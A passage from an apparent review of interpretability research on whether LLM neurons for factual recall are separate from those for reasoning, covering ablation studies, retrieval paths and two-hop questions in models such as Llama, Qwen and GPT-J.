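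Zeroing 3,000 neurons still left much of the recall intact. Accuracy fell to zero for only one relation in one model, the country of a landmark in the larger Llama, and zeroing more neurons caused further losses. Liu and colleagues conclude that different facts with the same relation depend on these neurons to different degrees. Some of the contrast with the single Obama cell comes from the method. Liu and colleagues set neurons to zero instead of reversing them. They also counted the outputs of all three weight matrices in an MLP block as neurons, so their total counts two parts of each hidden unit separately and includes the coordinates of the block's output.

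Some relations shared many of these units. The lists for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, perhaps because the two sets of questions were mostly about the same people. The lists for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position shared 297, compared with about 11 expected by chance among the smaller model's 835,584 units.

Overlap between two sets of neurons did not reliably predict how much zeroing one set would reduce accuracy on the other set's questions. In both models, zeroing the neurons for a person's sport greatly reduced accuracy on questions about their playing position, but zeroing the position neurons had no such effect on questions about the sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position. An overlap count can't show this one-way dependence because it is the same in both directions.

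Switching off some neurons even improved recall. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose when Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons for any of five other relations. They suggest that these neurons normally interfere with recall, and that a small model has less capacity to represent relations separately. Some of the gains could be noise, because each relation had 50 questions and going from 20 correct answers to 22 is a 10% improvement.

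### Several routes to the same fact

Researchers often describe recall as three stages:

1. Early attention heads gather the tokens of a name, such as "Angela" and "Merkel", at the last token of the name.
2. Early MLP blocks add information about the entity there.
3. The final position of the prompt extracts the requested fact.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran experiments on the second stage in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to find which layers have to process the name before the model can answer.

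One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German". They first froze the vectors at the name after each layer in turn, to find the earliest layer after which the name needed no further processing. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

Next, they looked for layers the model could skip. They gave the skipped layers the vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need to process Merkel's name in those layers. In their illustration, jumping from the input to layer 5 made the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 preserved "German". They call the set of necessary layers a path. The average path had about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen.

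They then repeated the search, allowing paths to end in later layers. For 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, they found a second path that also produced the right answer. These second paths were longer and typically ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the beginning of one path could also be joined to the end of the other.

The second paths are good evidence of redundancy, and Hochman and colleagues' search probably missed others because it tried only a small fraction of the possible combinations. But they don't know whether a model uses the second path when nobody intervenes. If the model uses it only as a backup, a causal ranking would miss the neurons on that path.

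The evidence that paths skip layers is weaker in Llama, where about a third of the first paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the usual view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". They also suggest why engineers can edit a fact in a layer other than the one where it seems to be stored. If retrieving the fact requires several steps, changing any necessary step may be enough to change the answer.

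The smallest unit they tested was a whole layer, so their results do not show how many neurons a fact requires. In Llama 3.1 8B, a path through five layers could depend on five neurons, one in each layer, or on most of the 71,680 neurons in those layers. So a fact can be spread over several layers and still depend on only a few neurons.

The early paths fit reasonably well with entity cells, since a cell in layer 2 could identify Merkel and the next few layers could add information about her. Another of Hochman and colleagues' tests fits less well. They copied the vector from the last token of a name into a different prompt and checked whether the model could reproduce the full name. This worked from at least one point on only 13% of the first paths in Llama and 9% in Qwen, so the models often retrieved a fact without first forming an identity that this test could detect. The entity may still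 have been represented in another form. Both models were also among those in which Yona and colleagues had found weaker evidence for entity cells.

### Many neurons that represent related concepts

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series on their attempt to reverse-engineer factual recall neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap cite it, along with 2024 research by Chughtai and colleagues, as part of the evidence that led many researchers to think facts are spread over many neurons. If they are, removing a fact neuron by neuron would be difficult, and the individual neurons might mean nothing on their own.

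In the first part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap agree with the first half of this view but dispute the second. They interpreted the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For the capital of France, for example, one neuron might add information about France and another might add information about European cities.

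This appears to conflict with the finding that altering one neuron can erase what a model knows about Obama. Both results can hold if that neuron supplies only part of the signal, because reversing and tripling its activation can do far more damage than switching it off. A model may also have a single neuron for a famous name but need many to connect that name to each fact.

Shone and Dunlap's results also weaken the superposition objection. A neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once (about 1% of cases or fewer), so a researcher can check what a shared neuron adds on a recall prompt and on a logic prompt. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

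The check has to use what the neuron adds, not what activates it. An automated description of the inputs that activate the John neuron from the earlier example doesn't mention "John", even though the neuron adds "John" through its negative activations, which reverse its output vector.

The possibility of reversal also limits what the 1% figure can show. A neuron could add one concept on recall prompts, when its activation is positive, and an unrelated one on logic prompts, when its activation is negative. It would appear in both lists even though it never adds both concepts at once. The figure also does not address the other half of superposition, in which a model represents a concept by a combination of many neurons. A model could do this even if each neuron has a clear meaning on its own.

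Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B handles reversal by treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he estimates that nearly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Nanda objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. One neuron in the essay responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", which Cammarata regards as a chain of related meanings. With such a broad definition, recall and logic could use the same "single-job" neuron for quite different purposes.

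When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each time the model processed text, its loss rose by only 2.9%. So most neurons contribute little to most predictions. But in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining 7.8% would be about 36,000 neurons, 360 times as many as in a top-100 list. The average loss over ordinary text could also hide serious damage to rare facts, since few tokens depend on them.

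Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from MLP neurons were as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Using the features therefore did not give shorter lists, even though researchers designed them to separate concepts that share neurons.

### Which step of recall a neuron list captures

These findings are consistent with each other if some steps of recall depend on a few neurons and others on many. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", one or a few neurons in early layers might identify France. Several layers might then add information about it, a larger group of middle-layer neurons might respond to "capital", and later neurons might raise the probability of "Paris". This account is plausible but not established, because no study described here has measured all of these steps for the same facts in the same model.

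The choices of prompts, tokens and scoring described earlier determine which of these neurons appear on the recall list. A list made from many country pairs and scored only at "is" would leave out the France cell and the neurons for "capital". It would consist mostly of neurons that select or promote answers.

Ranking neurons for France alone, at every token, would produce a very different list. It might include a neuron specific to France, which has no obvious role in the reasoning task of deciding whether Hannah is a snick, or in recalling Angela Merkel's mother tongue. The lists for the France and Merkel facts could therefore share almost no neurons, even though both tasks are factual recall.

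Low overlap between recall and logic is informative only if different kinds of recall overlap more with each other. In Liu and colleagues' study, the lists for occupation and playing position shared only about 10% of their units, even though these were two of the more closely related relations. If recall and logic also shared 10%, that would not show that logic is any more separate from recall than one kind of recall is from another.

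## Questions that need both recall and reasoning

The earlier question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas is a two-hop question. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and the prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin. Texas is called the bridge entity because it links the two hops. Many researchers call this reasoning because the model has to combine facts that may never have appeared together in its training data.

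Answering "What is the capital of the state Dallas is in?" requires recalling two facts and combining them. If recall and reasoning use separate neurons, the model should recall these facts with the same neurons it uses to answer "Which state is Dallas in?" and "What is the capital of Texas?", and combine them with other neurons. A researcher could test this by ranking neurons by their causal effect on the answer to each of the three questions, checking whether the top neurons for the combined question include those for the two simpler ones, and finding out what the remaining neurons do.

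### The neurons between Dallas and Austin

Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as part of a set of 50 questions about state capitals. They scored neurons with relevance patching, but compared each activation with zero instead of its value on a matched prompt. Their output measure was the sum of the five highest logits. They excluded 12 neurons by hand and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total, which left 257 for this question. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

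| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

They then multiplied each group's activations by factors from −4 to 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "State". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. For most questions in the full set, rescaling one "Say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The model still gave the right state, so it must have completed the first hop.

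The neurons that take the model from Dallas to Texas perform recall, because the prompt doesn't say where Dallas is. Arora and colleagues call mapping a city to its state a reasoning step, which is also fair, since the model uses Texas only to reach Austin. The same neurons can therefore count as recall or reasoning, depending on whether we consider what they retrieve or how the model uses it. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds to various places in Texas, so it may hold part of the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

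The "Say a capital" neurons are better candidates for a separate reasoning role, because they don't depend on the particular state. But a model also has to name a capital when it completes "The capital of France is". If the same neurons help with that prompt, they promote a type of answer and have no special role in combining facts.

The case study doesn't settle this, because it traces only the two-hop questions. It also selects 23 neurons for their readable descriptions and leaves out 234 others, which could include neurons that only combine facts, since those might be hard to describe.

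### Knowledge neurons in two-hop questions

An earlier study, *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), started from the single facts. It built a set of 4,550 two-hop questions, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The bridge entity, which links the two facts, is General Motors, and the answer is Mary Barra. The study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using only questions for which the model knew both facts.

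They found each fact's knowledge neurons with a version of Dai and colleagues' method, then measured those neurons' average activation during the two-hop question. The activation was 8% to 13% lower than when they asked about the fact alone. They took this as a sign that models often skip a step. For example, a model asked who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice might answer Mary Barra because the question is about the chairperson of a car manufacturer, without working out which company makes the car.

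They classed a correct answer as a shortcut if activity for either fact was well below its single-question level. Shortcuts made up 44% of correct answers from Mistral-7B, 39% from LLaMA2-7B and 28% from LLaMA3-8B. In most of these cases, the model seemed to use the second fact but not the first. When the prompt included worked examples that encouraged the model to write out its steps, shortcuts fell to 2–11% of correct answers.

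The researchers also amplified the knowledge neurons on questions the model had answered incorrectly, and set them to zero on questions it had answered correctly:

| Intervention | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers corrected by amplifying:** | | | |
| First fact's neurons | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Second fact's neurons | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| Both | 31% | 35% | 38% |
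| Random neurons | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| **Right answers lost by zeroing:** | | | |
| Both facts' neurons | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Random neurons | 9% | 26% | 4% |

They concluded that failures of recall cause more than a third of reasoning errors. The gains from amplifying the second fact's neurons are weak evidence for this, because the answer to the second fact is also the final answer. Dai and colleagues' method selects neurons that make the model more likely to output "Mary Barra", so amplifying them might produce her name even if the model had not followed the chain of facts.

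The first fact's neurons are a better test, since they favour "General Motors". Amplifying them still corrected about a fifth of the wrong answers. This was far more than amplifying random neurons did in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, but hardly more in LLaMA2-7B. This suggests that some neurons help to retrieve a fact both on its own and as the first hop of a longer question.

If zeroing a group of neurons has a large effect, that doesn't show that they carry a particular fact, even when zeroing random neurons has little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that had a large effect on questions about capitals when set to zero. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from questions about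 other capitals had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every country. These neurons supplied something the model needed for all the questions, and there was no evidence that they carried a particular fact. The knowledge neurons in the 2024 study might include many like them.

Later work does support its broader finding that models can recall two facts and still fail to combine them. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions. The models answered nearly all of the single-fact questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions.

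### Whether a fact uses the same neurons both times

The 2024 study's estimates of shortcuts assume that a fact has the same knowledge neurons in every context. The researchers state this assumption but don't test it. If a model retrieves a fact with different neurons when that fact is the second hop, the usual neurons will be less active, and ordinary recall will look like a shortcut.

There is good reason to expect this for the second hop, because a model processes each token through its layers in one direction. If it stores the capital of Texas only in layer 8 but doesn't identify Texas until layer 20, it can't go back to look up Austin. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) argues that transformers therefore appear to need a second copy of such facts in later layers.

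A second copy of the facts takes far less storage than memorising the answer to every two-hop question. With 1,000 people and 10 relationships, such as "boss" and "best friend", there are 10,000 facts and 100,000 two-hop questions. Each answer takes about 10 bits. Two copies of the facts would need about 200,000 bits, while all the two-hop answers would need about a million.

The timing problem also appears in *Back Attention* (2025). For single facts, the paper locates information about an entity's features in layers 7 to 20, and the step from those features to the answer in layers 20 to 31. If so, the model identifies the bridge entity only after most of the layers that would normally process it. In two-hop questions, some parameters that encode the second fact were still active, but they contributed less than the direct influence of the bridge entity, which could explain why models sometimes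 answer with the bridge entity.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by blocking attention between tokens. To answer single-fact questions, the model's upper layers didn't need information from the entity's position. On two-hop questions, blocking attention in the lower layers had almost no effect, which suggests that the second lookup happened in higher layers. The upper layers hadn't learned to do that lookup from training on single facts.

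Writing out the steps avoids the problem. Once the model has written "Texas", that word passes through every layer, as it would in a question about Texas alone. This fits the 2024 study's finding that when the prompt included worked examples, activity in both facts' knowledge neurons rose to between 1% and 17% above its level for the single questions.

A model may therefore use the same neurons for a fact on its own and as the first hop of a question, but different neurons when the fact is the second hop. If a researcher labels "What is the capital of Texas?" as recall and the Dallas question as reasoning, low overlap between the two lists of neurons might only mean that the model retrieved Austin in two different places.

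### Neurons that combine the facts

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for how GPT-J and Qwen3-8B link facts. In this account, "query neurons" activate "value neurons", which add information about an answer. When the question is which country Mark Trumbo's sport comes from, the bridge entity, basketball, acts through query neurons to activate the value neurons for the United States. Ablating 27 critical neurons reduced accuracy to 3.2%.

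If this is right, combining facts may not require neurons for logic, because the result of the first retrieval triggers the second. But the evidence for this link is indirect. Yang and colleagues identify query neurons by how well their vectors match the input patterns that activate other neurons. A close match shows that one neuron could activate another, but not that the model's answer depends on this link. The large effect of ablating 27 neurons also doesn't show that those neurons combine facts, since removing neurons that retrieve the answer could do the same damage.

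In a second experiment, Yavuz compared one hop with the full question more directly. One two-hop question led from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each two-hop question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, recorded their activations at the last token of the first-hop question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), and copied those values into the model as it processed the two-hop question. The answer then began with the bridge entity, such as Simba, in 9 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

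A few neurons can therefore determine whether the model answers with the bridge or continues to the final answer. But Yavuz selected them for their ability to weaken the final answer, and measured them only at the last token, where the model is about to name someone. They may just promote one name over another. Copying their values from an unrelated two-hop question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so some of the effect comes from disruption rather than information about Simba.

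Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the bridge, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons but each had the same effect. Two sets of neurons can therefore change the same answer to the same question in the same way without overlapping, which is another reason not to infer separate functions from zero overlap. This proportion may not be typical, since such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident.

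### The order in which facts appear

If recall comes early and reasoning late, the bridge entity should appear in earlier layers than the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B with two-, three- and four-hop questions. The main analysis used only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it knew every individual fact.

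They used a method called Patchscopes to find when each entity became readable. This copies the vector at one token and layer into a placeholder in another prompt, where the model has to describe whatever the placeholder stands for. If it describes Texas, the vector contained information about Texas. These are the average layers at which two entities first became readable:

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject's name | Final answer, at the last token |
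|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as the simple picture predicts. In three-hop questions, the answer appeared after the first bridge entity but before the second in both Llama and GPT-J. In four-hop questions, Llama's final answer appeared before the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. GPT-J's four-hop result is less clear and comes from only 42 questions.

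The bridge entity also appears in much earlier layers in the Llama results than *Back Attention* would suggest, which would leave more layers for the second hop. Part of the disagreement may come from the methods, because information can be readable in a vector long before it affects the answer.

To find which positions and layers matter for the answer, Liu and colleagues used a form of activation patching with three runs of the model:

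1. In the clean run, the model reads the original question.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the clean run but replace one activation with its value from the corrupted run.

The effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the patched run. They measured this effect for the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers, not for individual neurons. The effect measures how much an activation contributes. The evidence about order comes from Patchscopes.

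In GPT-J, early layers had a larger effect at the last few tokens than at the subject's name, and the effect at the last few tokens grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3-8B, the last few tokens mattered much less than the subject. Liu and colleagues suggest that a question's wording can lead a model to a likely answer before it has followed the chain, and that weaker models rely on this more. For instance, a model asked for a continent might favor "Europe" whatever the subject. This is consistent with the shortcuts reported in 2024.

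They propose that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, and that attention in later layers extracts the answer. This still separates early layers from late ones, but the late stage isn't necessarily reasoning. A model also has to extract the answer when it recalls a single fact, so the late stage could be the same kind of routing.

### Chained recall and premises in the prompt

Recall and reasoning cannot use separate neurons when the reasoning task consists of chained recall. A complete list of the causal neurons for the Dallas question must include neurons that retrieve facts from the weights, and those are "factual memory" neurons by definition. Some may differ from the neurons that retrieve the same facts when asked alone, but that would separate two ways of recalling a fact, not recall from logic. The claim of separate neurons can therefore hold only for reasoning from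 premises in the prompt, as in the question about Hannah the blint.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) also found that models chained facts much more accurately when the prompt supplied them than when they had to be recalled from memory. It tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, all three models answered at least 94% of questions correctly with up to three hops. When the models had to recall the facts, they answered 37% to 64% correctly with two hops and at most 12% with four or more, although they knew every fact.

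The models could follow a short chain of facts but often failed when they also had to recall those facts. Success at chaining facts given in the prompt is therefore a poor guide to success at chaining remembered ones, though both are called multi-hop reasoning. The experiment measured only answers, so it doesn't show that the two tasks use different neurons.

Even when the prompt states the premises, a model can still use recall if the names are real, as in the earlier question about Paris. With invented names and six hops, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29%, and the other two models did no better than chance. With real names, six-hop accuracy was between 36% and 71%, presumably because the models could also draw on memory. A logic prompt that uses real names could therefore lead to recall neurons being listed as logic neurons.
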